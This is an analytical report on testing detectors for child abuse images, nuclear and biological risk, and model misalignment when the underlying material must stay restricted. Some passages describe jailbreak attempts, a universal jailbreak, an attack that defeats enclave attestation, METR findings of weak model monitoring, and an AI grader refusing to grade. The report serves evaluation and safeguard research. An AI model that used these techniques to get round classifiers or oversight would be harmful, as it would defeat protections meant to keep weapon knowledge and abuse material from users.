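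Five police examples of each place evidently helped a good deal. With public examples, the model could hardly recognise living rooms in the police images and mistook most of them for bedrooms or children's rooms. The two scores use different measures, so the true gap may not be exactly 20 points. But the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to avoid real material completely, because an officer had to find and label the examples used to get the better score.

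The 43.4% is still better than the 36.7% that Valois and colleagues obtained on a different sample of police images. Their network was trained on about 365,000 labelled photographs from Places8, and it did slightly better than the few-shot model on public test photographs, scoring 71.6% against 69.3% under comparable rules. Training on so many public photographs seems to have made their network too dependent on how the rooms in them look.

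The RCPD result is the only one of the four that concerns abuse itself. *Classifying by Proxy* (Ernesto, Caetano et al., 2026) reports that the few-shot model's recall on this test was 91.0%. Its balanced accuracy of 65.4% implies that it was right about only 40% of the harmless images and flagged the other 60%. On an upload service where one image in a thousand is prohibited, fewer than two flags in a thousand would be correct. The model might be more useful on a suspect's computer, where abuse images are far more common, but an officer who skipped every image it did not flag would miss about one abuse image in eleven.

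Coelho and colleagues recognize that the room in a picture can't establish whether the picture shows abuse. They imagine police having a collection of proxy models, each covering one aspect of an image. In *Attention over scene graphs*, Barros, Caetano and colleagues (2025) extract more information from the setting by converting each picture into a diagram of its objects and their relationships, then classifying the diagram. This method reached a balanced accuracy of 74.3% on RCPD.

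### Combining seven models

Ernesto and colleagues built something close to that library from seven existing models: one each for nudity, objects and body poses, two for scenes (including the few-shot network), one for age and perceived gender, and a simple measure of skin tone. If a picture shows several people, the system uses the age features of the one who looks youngest, because a single child is enough to make a sexual image illegal.

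The system uses the models' features, a total of 7,041 numbers for each image, rather than counting their verdicts as votes. One version compresses these to 753 numbers. A program called XGBoost then learns which patterns in the numbers indicate abuse by building a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

The paper's most prominent figure is a balanced accuracy of 91.9% on RCPD. That is the best score among the 127 combinations of the seven models, measured on the same images used to choose between them. Choosing the best of so many scores tends to pick out a lucky one. The winning combination scored 87.0% on the fifth of RCPD set aside for a final test.

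They also replaced the seven models with DINO, a general-purpose image model not designed for any of these tasks. It scored 86.1% on the final test. It found more of the abuse images (86.5% against 84.0%), but its precision was lower (77.5% against 82.9%). The test had only about 430 images, so the 0.9-point difference in balanced accuracy could easily be chance. The seven models had a clearer lead in a second experiment, in which the researchers divided the data into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. The seven models averaged 90.0% and DINO 87.0%, and the seven were ahead in all five tests.

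Earlier systems did much worse on RCPD:

| System | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuDetective | 57.4% | 41.2% | 78.7% |
| Macedo and colleagues | 79.8% | 64.6% | 68.6% |
| Barros and colleagues | 74.3% (balanced) | 76.6% | not given |
| Coelho and colleagues | 65.4% | 91.0% | 60.6% |
| Ernesto and colleagues | 90.0% (balanced) | 87.5% | 88.6% |

The comparison favors the newest system because XGBoost had trained on most of RCPD before each test, while the few-shot model saw ten RCPD images at a time and its weights did not change. Some of the 25-point gap between them must come from training directly on real material, but nobody has measured how much.

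Training the last layer, XGBoost, on features of real abuse images also weakens the original case for substitutes. Ernesto and colleagues treat that layer as restricted because of this training and do not distribute it. Anyone can still obtain and inspect the seven models that feed into it, but another police force would have to retrain it on its own images.

Inspection is already useful. The researchers estimated how much each model contributed to the system's decisions and found that the nudity model contributed far more than the others. On its own, it scored 90.5%, compared with 91.9% for the best combination on the same images. The police officer who examined its output noticed that it placed pictures of girls in swimwear near adult pornography, but not pictures of boys. An ordinary holiday photograph of a girl may therefore be more likely to raise a false alarm than one of a boy.

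The high score for nudity probably results from RCPD's definition of abuse, which covers any image that shows a child of up to about 13 together with nudity or sexual activity. A perfect nudity detector that ignored age would flag all 836 abuse images and the 286 images of adult pornography. If no other image contained nudity, it would clear the remaining 1,016 and reach a balanced accuracy of 89%. RCPD is therefore a weak test of whether a system can tell a child from an adult, which is the distinction that matters most in law. The age model, used alone, scored between 52% and 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

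### What the substitutes leave out

Police told Coelho and colleagues that the bedrooms in the public photographs looked "magazine-like". Real homes are more varied and often badly lit. The scarcity of people in public photographs may be a bigger problem than the decor. Valois and colleagues point out that most public photographs of rooms show few people or none, while every abuse image has someone in it. Their model had learned to associate people with dressing rooms and children with children's rooms. It sometimes classified police images as dressing rooms, although the sample contained none.

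A small side experiment supports this explanation. The researchers collected 80 more photographs, some from a project that documents homes around the world, including many poor ones. The model classified 62 correctly, or 77.5%, so unfamiliar homes did not cause many errors. Adding over five million computer-generated views of rooms to the training data didn't help, perhaps because many of them showed the same few rooms from different angles. Photographs of ordinary people in ordinary rooms might be a better substitute, but the researchers had not tried them and warned that they could introduce new biases.

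Nudity is an even less reliable guide. Parents take innocent pictures of babies in the bath, and in some abusive pictures everyone is dressed. When police drew 615 images at random for Valois and colleagues, 302 came from a category of suspected abuse material that contains no nudity. A nudity detector would miss nearly all of these. RCPD can't reveal this weakness because its definition of abuse requires nudity or sexual activity.

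Detectors trained on adult pornography have a related problem. The people in it are, at least in principle, consenting adults, so the training data contains no examples of coercion. In 2014 Schulze and colleagues found that software relying on bare skin easily confused abuse images with legal pornography, and they improved it by adding an analysis of the picture's emotional tone. Human analysts also use information from outside the picture, such as what else was on the same device. A classifier that processes one image at a time can't use that information, whatever its training data.

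Age estimation could in principle separate the two, but most age estimators need a face, and more than 170 samples in RCPD show children whose faces are not visible. Even experts find it hard to judge teenagers' ages. In one study cited by Laranjeira and colleagues, specialists in adolescent development were shown pictures of young-looking women and mistook the women for adolescents in two out of three pictures.

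A model can also perform worse on one public collection than on another. Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Neglected Risks*, asked a general image-and-language model whether photographs contained children. It found 99.0% of them in a sample from Brazilian Instagram accounts but only 71.7% in a larger international collection. Some of the drop came from wrong labels in the second collection, where annotators had marked many adult women as girls, but the model also mistook real teenagers for adults.

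### Where the substitutes come from

Software can't learn to recognise children without pictures of children, and few of the children in research collections agreed to be included. One collection for estimating age has more than 19,000 faces of under-18s from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Another has around 24,000 images of minors, some from search engines. A UNICEF report on children's data recommends against collecting such pictures without proper consent.

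The objection concerns safety as well as privacy, because a collection that researchers assemble to protect children could help someone harm them. In its analysis of LAION-5B, Human Rights Watch (2024) warned that image generators trained on photographs of real children can now produce a convincing likeness of any child from a few pictures, or even one. It also reported that people had used such tools to make explicit images from innocent photographs.

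Researchers have tried to limit the danger. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) provides only web links to its 1,675 images of children for testing detectors, so a family can prevent further downloads by removing a picture from the web. This helps only families who know that their picture is in the dataset. Caetano and colleagues would prefer developers to remove children's pictures from general training data, but they needed 701 photographs of children to test the removal software.

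Publishing the finished models also carries a risk. Coelho and colleagues and Ernesto and colleagues both acknowledge that a criminal could use such software to look for abuse images instead of removing them. Ernesto and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the last layer private, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the complete system.

Some substitutes have turned out to be unlawful. NudeNet, a public collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors, had been available for download since June 2019. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported that nearly 680 of the images were known or suspected abuse images or other harmful pictures of minors. More than 120 showed victims whom the centre could identify or already knew. The number may be higher, because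 the review did not search for new material.

That is about one image in a thousand, but it undermines the main promises of the approach. Researchers who downloaded the collection unknowingly had illegal files on their computers, and the models they trained had learned from pictures of real victims. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet or used either the collection or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined closely, 13 had used the images and 29 the classifier. Anyone who builds a detector on that classifier also relies on what it learned from those images, even without downloading them. The centre now wants ethics boards to ask where training images come from, and dataset distributors to have an authorised body check the images first.

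## Letting a small authorised group see the material

The Canadian centre could find the abuse images in NudeNet because its analysts may lawfully look at such pictures. Supporters of a third approach point out that every method of supervision depends on such people at some stage. Analysts must confirm each image before it can be used for matching, and the few-shot classifier did much better with examples that police had labelled. Supporters conclude that organisations should plan for this dependence by giving a few people access to the material under strict conditions and passing on only what everyone else is allowed to have.

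The argument is hardest to avoid with nuclear weapons. An engineer who reads a chatbot's answer about weapon physics can't tell whether it repeats a textbook or reveals a secret, because governments don't publish a list of their secrets. Harmless substitutes are little help to someone who doesn't know what the substitutes should resemble. At workshops in 2025, specialists warned that it is hard to make progress on these risks without nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026). (The Forum is an industry body for the leading AI companies.)

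### Designing the arrangement

Whoever sets up such an arrangement has four decisions to make:

1. Who may look. Reviewers need legal permission or clearance, and enough expertise to give the right answer.
2. Where the material stays, for example on a police computer with no internet connection or on a government's classified network.
3. What moves. Either the material goes to the AI model, or the model goes to the material.
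4. What comes out. This may be a score, labels for single items, a list of warning signs or a written verdict.

For abuse images, the software is nearly always moved to where the images are held, because every copy of the images is a further risk to the victims. Commercial AI models are harder to move, because the model may be its owner's most valuable property and needs powerful computers that a secure site may not have.

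Choosing what to release involves a trade-off between secrecy and usefulness. A single score reveals almost nothing about the material, but a developer who learns only that a classifier missed 40 items out of 300 doesn't know what to fix. Describing the 40 items would help a great deal, but it would also reveal part of what the arrangement is meant to protect.

### Sending code to the police

Coelho and colleagues sent their room classifier to Brazilian police, who returned only scores. *A Benchmark Methodology for Child Pornography Detection* (Macedo, Costa and dos Santos, 2018) had introduced the RCPD collection so that researchers could compare systems on the same images in this way.

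Australian researchers have built a more automated version. In *The Data Airlock*, Rolan, Dalins and Wilson describe a system for "eyes-off" data science, in which a researcher's program runs on restricted data that the researcher never sees. The host of any such system has to inspect the program's output, because a program that can read the images could also copy them into its results.

This protection makes debugging slow and clumsy. A developer would normally open a classifier's worst mistakes and look for a pattern. Here an officer has to do it, and each request takes up the officer's time and exposes them to more of the material. Researchers learned that one system placed pictures of girls in swimwear near adult pornography only because an officer noticed it.

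Researchers also have to accept the police's labels. RCPD's labels, for example, use a narrow definition of abuse. Better code can't fix that, because someone with access to the images would have to label them again under a different definition.

### The nuclear classifier

The best-documented arrangement for weapons knowledge is between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile. They began working together in April 2024 and announced a classifier for nuclear conversations in August 2025. The US Department of Energy's national laboratories also took part.

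In this case the model went to the secrets. Anthropic put a version of Claude that was then among the most advanced into a Top Secret computing environment, as Gault (2025) reports in *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*. The work then went through these steps:

1. For about a year, NNSA staff carried out *red teaming*, which means deliberately trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a model.
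2. The agency used what it learned to write a list of risk indicators. These are signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote them at a level of classification that allowed Anthropic to have them.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that can assess conversations as they happen.
4. Starting from example prompts that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated a test set of synthetic prompts, some concerning and some harmless.
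5. Anthropic ran the classifier on the prompts and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked that they agreed with the intended labels.
6. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response and repeated the cycle.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test set had more than 300 prompts. To protect privacy, Anthropic generated them instead of using real conversations, a company spokesperson said. The NNSA and Anthropic therefore did not share classified information or users' conversations with each other.

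The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and missed the other 5.2%. It flagged none of the harmless prompts, and its overall accuracy was 96.2%. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first described the 5.2% as harmless conversations wrongly flagged, and later printed a correction.

These three figures also imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2), if the only errors were misses, which were 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts. In a set of 300, that is about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 harmless ones. The absence of false positives among so few harmless prompts does not support Anthropic's suggestion that the system would not flag legitimate discussions. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would produce no false positives in such a test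 nearly half the time. On live traffic, where almost every conversation about nuclear topics is harmless, a 1% rate could produce far more false alarms than correct flags.

A larger test of the same kind would still have a limitation, because the NNSA both wrote the indicators that shaped the classifier and supplied the test examples. A high score therefore shows that the classifier applies the NNSA's list well, but it is much weaker evidence that the list covers what a weapon maker would ask. NNSA staff could use what they know to check the list's coverage, but neither party has published such a check.

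Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raised a related objection with Gault. Khlaaf argued that if Claude had never been trained on sensitive nuclear material, a failure to extract any would not mean that the testers' questions were thorough, because the model might have had nothing to reveal. This is a good reason not to treat the year of red teaming as proof that Claude was safe. The objection is weaker against the classifier, because NNSA staff could draw on their own knowledge as well as Claude's answers when they wrote the indicators.

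### What happened on live traffic

Anthropic then ran the classifier experimentally on a percentage of Claude's real traffic, where it soon produced false positives, which had been absent from the test. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, gave enough context to identify these conversations as harmless.

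Anthropic also reported that the classifier caught deliberately concerning prompts sent to Claude by some of its own red teamers, who did not know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the red teamers did not write the prompts with the classifier in mind. But they were still employees imitating attackers. Anthropic described the live performance as good but did not publish the number of flags or the share that were correct, and the number of misses is unknown.

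The classifier's misses are especially hard to find because access to real conversations and knowledge of the secrets are split between two organisations. Anthropic can read flagged conversations but doesn't have the NNSA's classified knowledge. The NNSA has that knowledge but, as the two sides describe their arrangement, works with synthetic prompts. Both could therefore miss a real conversation that touched on a secret missing from the indicators. To close this gap, cleared specialists would have to examine a sample of real conversations, including ones the classifier let through, and users might reasonably object to a weapons agency reading them.

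Some specialists would rather reduce the need for classified knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum suggests concentrating on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear sites instead of weapon design, because an attacker's main obstacle is getting the material. It wants tests that use no sensitive or classified information, which would let many more people check the results. Some of the difficulty would remain, since the weaknesses of particular sites are often secret too. The Forum also worries that AI could combine scattered public facts about a site into something useful to an attacker. A list of indicators is poorly suited to that danger because each fact may look harmless by itself.

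### Expert panels in biology

Biology has no equivalent of the NNSA's list. Much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers or in the practical experience of laboratory workers, so AI companies and government institutes recruit biologists to write questions and grade answers. The companies and institutes publish scores but keep most of the questions private.

The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 322 questions about solving practical problems in virology experiments. Virologists wrote the questions. Other virologists answered questions in their own specialities, with internet access, and scored 22.1% on average. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists.

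OpenAI has used a similar test. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), scientists wrote up 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves and added three troubleshooting questions to each. Twelve other experts with doctorates took the test. OpenAI adopted their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as a reference point for its models.

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the long written plans against a detailed rubric. The group with the model averaged 63%, about 2.5 times the internet group's 25%. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards, saying it could not rule out that they were necessary.

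Government testers do much the same. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares models with PhD-level experts in biology and chemistry but does not include the questions.

None of these scores measures how often two experts, working separately, would give the same grade to the same answer. The virologists may have scored 22.1% because the questions were extremely hard. The format also lowered their score, because many questions required people to pick every correct statement and no incorrect ones. But some virologists may have had good reasons for disagreeing with the official answers, and outsiders can't check this without seeing the questions.

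A public test suggests how large this problem could be. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a collection of very difficult academic questions, written and reviewed by experts and mostly published. In 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory, checked the chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. The exam's makers did their own review and estimated about 18%. The two groups could argue over the figures because anyone could read the questions. A restricted test might contain as many errors, but only a handful of people would be able to notice them.

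### Tiered access to hazardous data

An organisation can divide its data by hazard and set stricter conditions for access to the more dangerous parts. IBBIS does this with the unpublished parts of Wittmann and colleagues' DNA screening study, which it holds in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the software for redesigning proteins. Researchers apply to IBBIS for access, and a committee of biosecurity experts considers whether the person and the purpose are legitimate. Approved researchers sign an agreement that can require secrecy.

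Under the plan, IBBIS can also release data that is no longer dangerous, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. These provisions are useful because a hazard often becomes less serious once manufacturers have updated their screening, but secrecy tends to continue by default.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026) proposes a similar scheme, with five "Biosecurity Data Levels", for the data that developers use to train biological AI models. Most data would remain open, and the strictest controls would apply to the small part most likely to give a model dangerous abilities.

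Tiered access lets more people check a result than a closed panel does. A sceptical biologist can apply to see Wittmann and colleagues' data and try to repeat the analysis, whereas nobody outside the NNSA and Anthropic can do this for the nuclear test. But the committee decides which applicants are legitimate, and researchers outside well-known institutions may find it harder to qualify.

### When the reviewers share a mistake

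Most of these panels are small, and their members often have similar training. Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three reviewers label the same items, each is right 90% of the time, and the majority decides. On one panel, the reviewers' mistakes are independent. On another, all three have learned the same wrong rule, which misleads them on 6% of the items, and their other mistakes are independent.

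| | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer is right | 90% | 90% |
| All three agree | 73% | 88.5% |
| The majority is right | 97.2% | 93.5% |

The panel with shared mistakes agrees more often but is right less often, so anyone who saw only the agreement rates would choose the worse panel. The NNSA's confirmation of the classifier's results is open to the same doubt, because the NNSA had also written the indicators. Specialists trained at another country's weapons laboratory might have found different gaps.

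Raw agreement is also misleading when harmful items are rare. Suppose that two reviewers read 1,000 conversations and flag ten each, but only five of these are the same. They agree on 990 conversations, or 99%, although they disagree about half of the conversations that each of them flagged. Statisticians correct for this with *Cohen's kappa*, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

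kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each flagged 1% of conversations at random would agree 98.02% of the time, because both would flag 0.01% and both would pass 98.01%. With an observed agreement of 99%, kappa is therefore (0.99 − 0.9802) ÷ (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. An organisation can publish this number without revealing anything about the conversations.

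Even a correct set of indicators becomes outdated. The false alarms about the Middle East arose because ordinary conversations had changed subject. A change in what dangerous users ask for would be harder to detect, because it would cause missed cases instead of false alarms. The indicators announced in 2025 also came partly from tests of models that are now well behind the best. Newer models can help with longer and more complex work, so the conversations that matter may look different. Only people with access can revise the list, and outsiders can't tell when a revision is overdue.

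### Verdicts that outsiders can't check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published several reviews of evidence that the public cannot see in full. Anthropic withheld the evidence for commercial and security reasons, not because it would be illegal or traumatic to read. As with the nuclear classifier, readers still receive a verdict and have to decide how far to trust it.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that there was little risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from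 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read the public version just as carefully would have judged the monitoring too favourably. The case supports letting authorised reviewers see everything and shows how much readers can miss when a company chooses which examples to publish.

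The public report also described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was literally consistent with that figure, but most readers would have assumed a lower one.

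METR's own findings on this subject are also hard to check. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its staff were very uncertain how to put it together. Readers can't try a different interpretation without seeing the evidence.

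Access can also expose simple mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed the part about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a negative one. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. Publishing only the verdict "agree" would have hidden most of this, so reviewers should publish their reasons too whenever they can.

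Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for its findings to be trusted. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that an organisation of about 35 people can't monitor a company with thousands of employees. Gyges also objects that METR accepts free use of AI companies' models, has close social ties to their staff and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR lacks the legal powers of bank supervisors, to whom Anthropic's chief executive compared such evaluators.

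The concern about dependence is sound, but METR's later reviews don't read like the work of a captured organisation. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, although it removed nothing. Under the new terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report. A veto makes even favourable reviews less convincing, because readers can't know whether an unfavourable one would have appeared.

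### Adding a second panel

Supporters of restricted access reply to these objections, among other things, that another panel can repeat part of the work. NCMEC, for example, had Concentrix re-examine its list of abuse images. The check was persuasive because a separate company carried it out, and NCMEC could publish the result without releasing any images.

A second panel is most useful if its members trained elsewhere and don't see the first panel's answers. To test how careful the reviewers are, the organisers can mix in items whose correct label is already known. For abuse images, a second panel means that more people view the material, and for weapons knowledge it requires a second group that already has the expertise. Two governments with nuclear weapons could in principle check each other's indicators, though each would learn something about what the other considers worth hiding.

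METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a different approach, in which one group of reviewers examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A reviewer who sees several companies can notice when one gives much thinner evidence than the others. But the group's mistakes would affect all four assessments.

### Testing without revealing the data

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems*, argue that outside testing will work well only if it protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's test. One way to do that is a *secure enclave*, a protected area of a computer whose contents stay encrypted even to the machine's owner. A test could work like this:

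1. The company and the agency agree on a testing program, and both read its code.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip computes the program's hash and signs it with a built-in key. This step is called *attestation*.
3. Both sides check the signature and confirm that the hash belongs to the program they agreed on. The company then sends its model in encrypted form, and the agency sends its questions and answers.
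4. The program runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the agreed result, such as the number of correct answers.

This arrangement keeps the questions from the company and the model from the agency. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried it with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using public stand-ins for both the model and the questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth, Marino and Beresford, 2025) goes further, presenting a prototype that lets outsiders confirm that a particular model received a particular score on a particular test. That would answer one objection to restricted results, which is that someone could secretly substitute a safer model or easier questions.

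Academic researchers showed in 2025, with an attack called TEE.fail, that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the attestation on recent chips. The two sides would therefore still need to agree on who looks after the machine. If a company can run the test as often as it likes, small changes in the score between runs also gradually reveal individual answers. The agency can prevent this by limiting the number of runs.

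An enclave also cannot check whether the agency's answers are right. If a panel of biologists mislabelled a fifth of the questions, the enclave would correctly compute and certify a score based on those wrong labels. Long answers are even harder to score because someone has to read and grade them, and that person needs the same authorisation as before.

### Publishing the method

Organisations can publish a good deal about how they reached a result while withholding the material. Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. It could add details that wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, such as how many specialists checked the labels, how often they disagreed and how many labels they changed. Another such detail is whether the 94.8% came from prompts kept out of the earlier rounds of adjustment,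 since a classifier usually does better on prompts that its developers have already used to improve it.

METR's reports state whether a company removed anything and whether the findings depended on it, and its assessment of Anthropic's research includes a table of the evidence that it could and could not discuss. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read passages missing from the public version and judged the redactions against four criteria. This practice at least lets readers distinguish a conclusion that rests on public evidence from one that they have to take on trust. But METR found that some of Anthropic's redactions were difficult to describe clearly without revealing what the company had asked it to remove.

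## Relying on machine judges and on the inside of the model

NCMEC received far more unique images and videos in 2025 than its analysts labelled. A small authorised group can't keep up with such volumes, and adding reviewers exposes more people to the material. A fourth approach would give the work to machines. One AI model would write the training examples, another would judge the content, and software would examine the inside of a suspect model instead of its output.

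In theory, this is the most attractive of the four approaches. If nobody sees the material, it can't traumatise anyone or teach anyone how to make a weapon. A machine judge can check every decision, including those on the millions of items that a classifier let through and no human reviewer would open. When the rules change, a developer can have a model relabel everything without calling the specialists back. Checking ten times as much content also takes more computers but no more reviewers.

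### Teaching a classifier from written rules

For text, the best-known version is in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). People write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what a chatbot may and may not discuss. One of Anthropic's example rules permits recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas.

The method is easiest to follow with a harmless secret. Suppose that a mustard maker runs a chatbot for customers and wants to stop it from giving away the recipe for its hot mustard. The work would go like this:

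1. People write the rules. Customers may ask about allergies, storage and how mustard is made in general. The chatbot must not reveal the quantities or timings for the hot mustard.
2. A language model invents thousands of questions and answers for each rule. Some are harmless, such as a reply about gluten. Others break a rule, such as a reply that gives the ratio of brown seeds to yellow ones.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them into other languages and rewriting them in other styles.
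4. Each example takes its label from the rule it illustrates, so nobody has to read and label it.
5. A classifier learns from the examples to separate the two kinds. Anthropic adds a set of ordinary harmless questions from a contractor at this stage, to reduce false positives.
6. The finished classifier checks real conversations and blocks those that seem to break a rule.

The invented replies don't have to contain a correct recipe, since the classifier only needs to learn what such a reply looks like. But when the subject is weapons, a capable model may write something partly correct, so the training set may need as much protection as the answers the classifier is meant to block.

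The examples cover only what the rule-writers thought of. Suppose a customer asks how much of each seed the firm would order for 10,000 jars. A correct reply would reveal the recipe, but the rule-writers were thinking about cooking rather than purchasing. The model could rephrase a thousand questions about cooking without producing that one. A test set generated from the same rules would have the same gap, so the classifier could get a perfect score and still miss the question. (For the nuclear classifier, NNSA experts at least compared the labels on Anthropic's synthetic prompts with their own knowledge.) Anthropic replies that developers can quickly adapt the rules when somebody finds a gap, but misses usually go unnoticed.

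### Results for biology and chemistry

Most published tests of these classifiers measure how well they resist *jailbreaks*, ways of wording a request that get round a chatbot's restrictions. When Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts against Claude, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The company then invited the public to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. In a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, and one of the four had found a *universal* jailbreak, which works for nearly any forbidden question.

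The first version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that adds much less. While a language model works, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the conversation seems. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe requires almost no extra computation.

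In the new system, a probe checks every conversation. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also scores the conversation, and the system blocks or allows it based on a weighted average of the two scores. During a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% to the classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a "high-risk" failure when a tester's method got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

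| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk failures found | Live queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides of the conversation | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the clearest result. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at about 1% of what the model itself uses. It also describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, but the comparison is with the 0.38% published for the first version. That figure represented about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant. Compared with the older design in the table, the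 drop is about a third, and two of the other designs flagged less than the final one.

The gain in security is also less certain than the table suggests. At the older design's failure rate, testers would have found between three and four failures in 198,000 attempts on average, but about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by luck. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for the third design in the table, but experts outside the bounty programme did, after considerable effort.

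A flag rate of 0.05% is low, but the system's precision could still be poor. In a million queries it would flag 500, and if only ten of the million were dangerous, at least 490 of those flags would be wrong.

In the most recent example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Blocked questions went to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so users still got an answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked so many questions to leave a wide safety margin while it refined the classifier. Over several weeks it rewrote the rules with advice from inside and outside experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the number of biology questions sent to Opus 5 fell by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design are still sent to Opus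 5.

Experts moved the boundary in weeks by editing rules. Relabeling examples by hand would have taken far longer. The wide margin was also a sensible way to handle unforeseen questions, because a classifier that blocks nearly all biology doesn't depend on anyone having anticipated them. The revised version relies more on the rules being complete. Anthropic reports that this version "would still generally trigger" on harmful content but gives no miss rate. Without one, the 85% is hard to judge, since a classifier that flagged nothing would have achieved 100%.

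### When the judge shares the mistake

People do very little of the checking in these studies. In Cunningham and colleagues' study, a language model wrote the training examples, and an earlier classifier built from Claude supplied the scores that the probe learned from. In the jailbreak tests, language models wrote the marking scheme and graded the answers. If all of these models wrongly treated a dangerous answer as harmless, the classifier would let it through, the grader would not count a failure, and every number in the table would stay the same.

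Restricted content can also cause an AI judge to refuse to grade. In Anthropic's public challenge, Claude, which graded the answers, refused to grade about 1% of them overall and 10% for one question. The company later calculated that regrading would have changed 0.26% of all results, so the refusals did little harm. They were also easy to notice, unlike confident wrong grades.

Take a classifier that checks 1,000 prohibited items and misses 100. A second AI model rechecks everything the classifier let through, and the developer uses what it finds to estimate recall. The judge would find 90% of prohibited items in general, but it may do worse on the ones that the classifier missed:

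| How the judge's errors relate to the classifier's | Misses the judge finds | Estimated recall | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90 | 90.9% | 90% |
| Largely shared | 30 | 96.8% | 90% |
| Identical | 0 | 100% | 90% |

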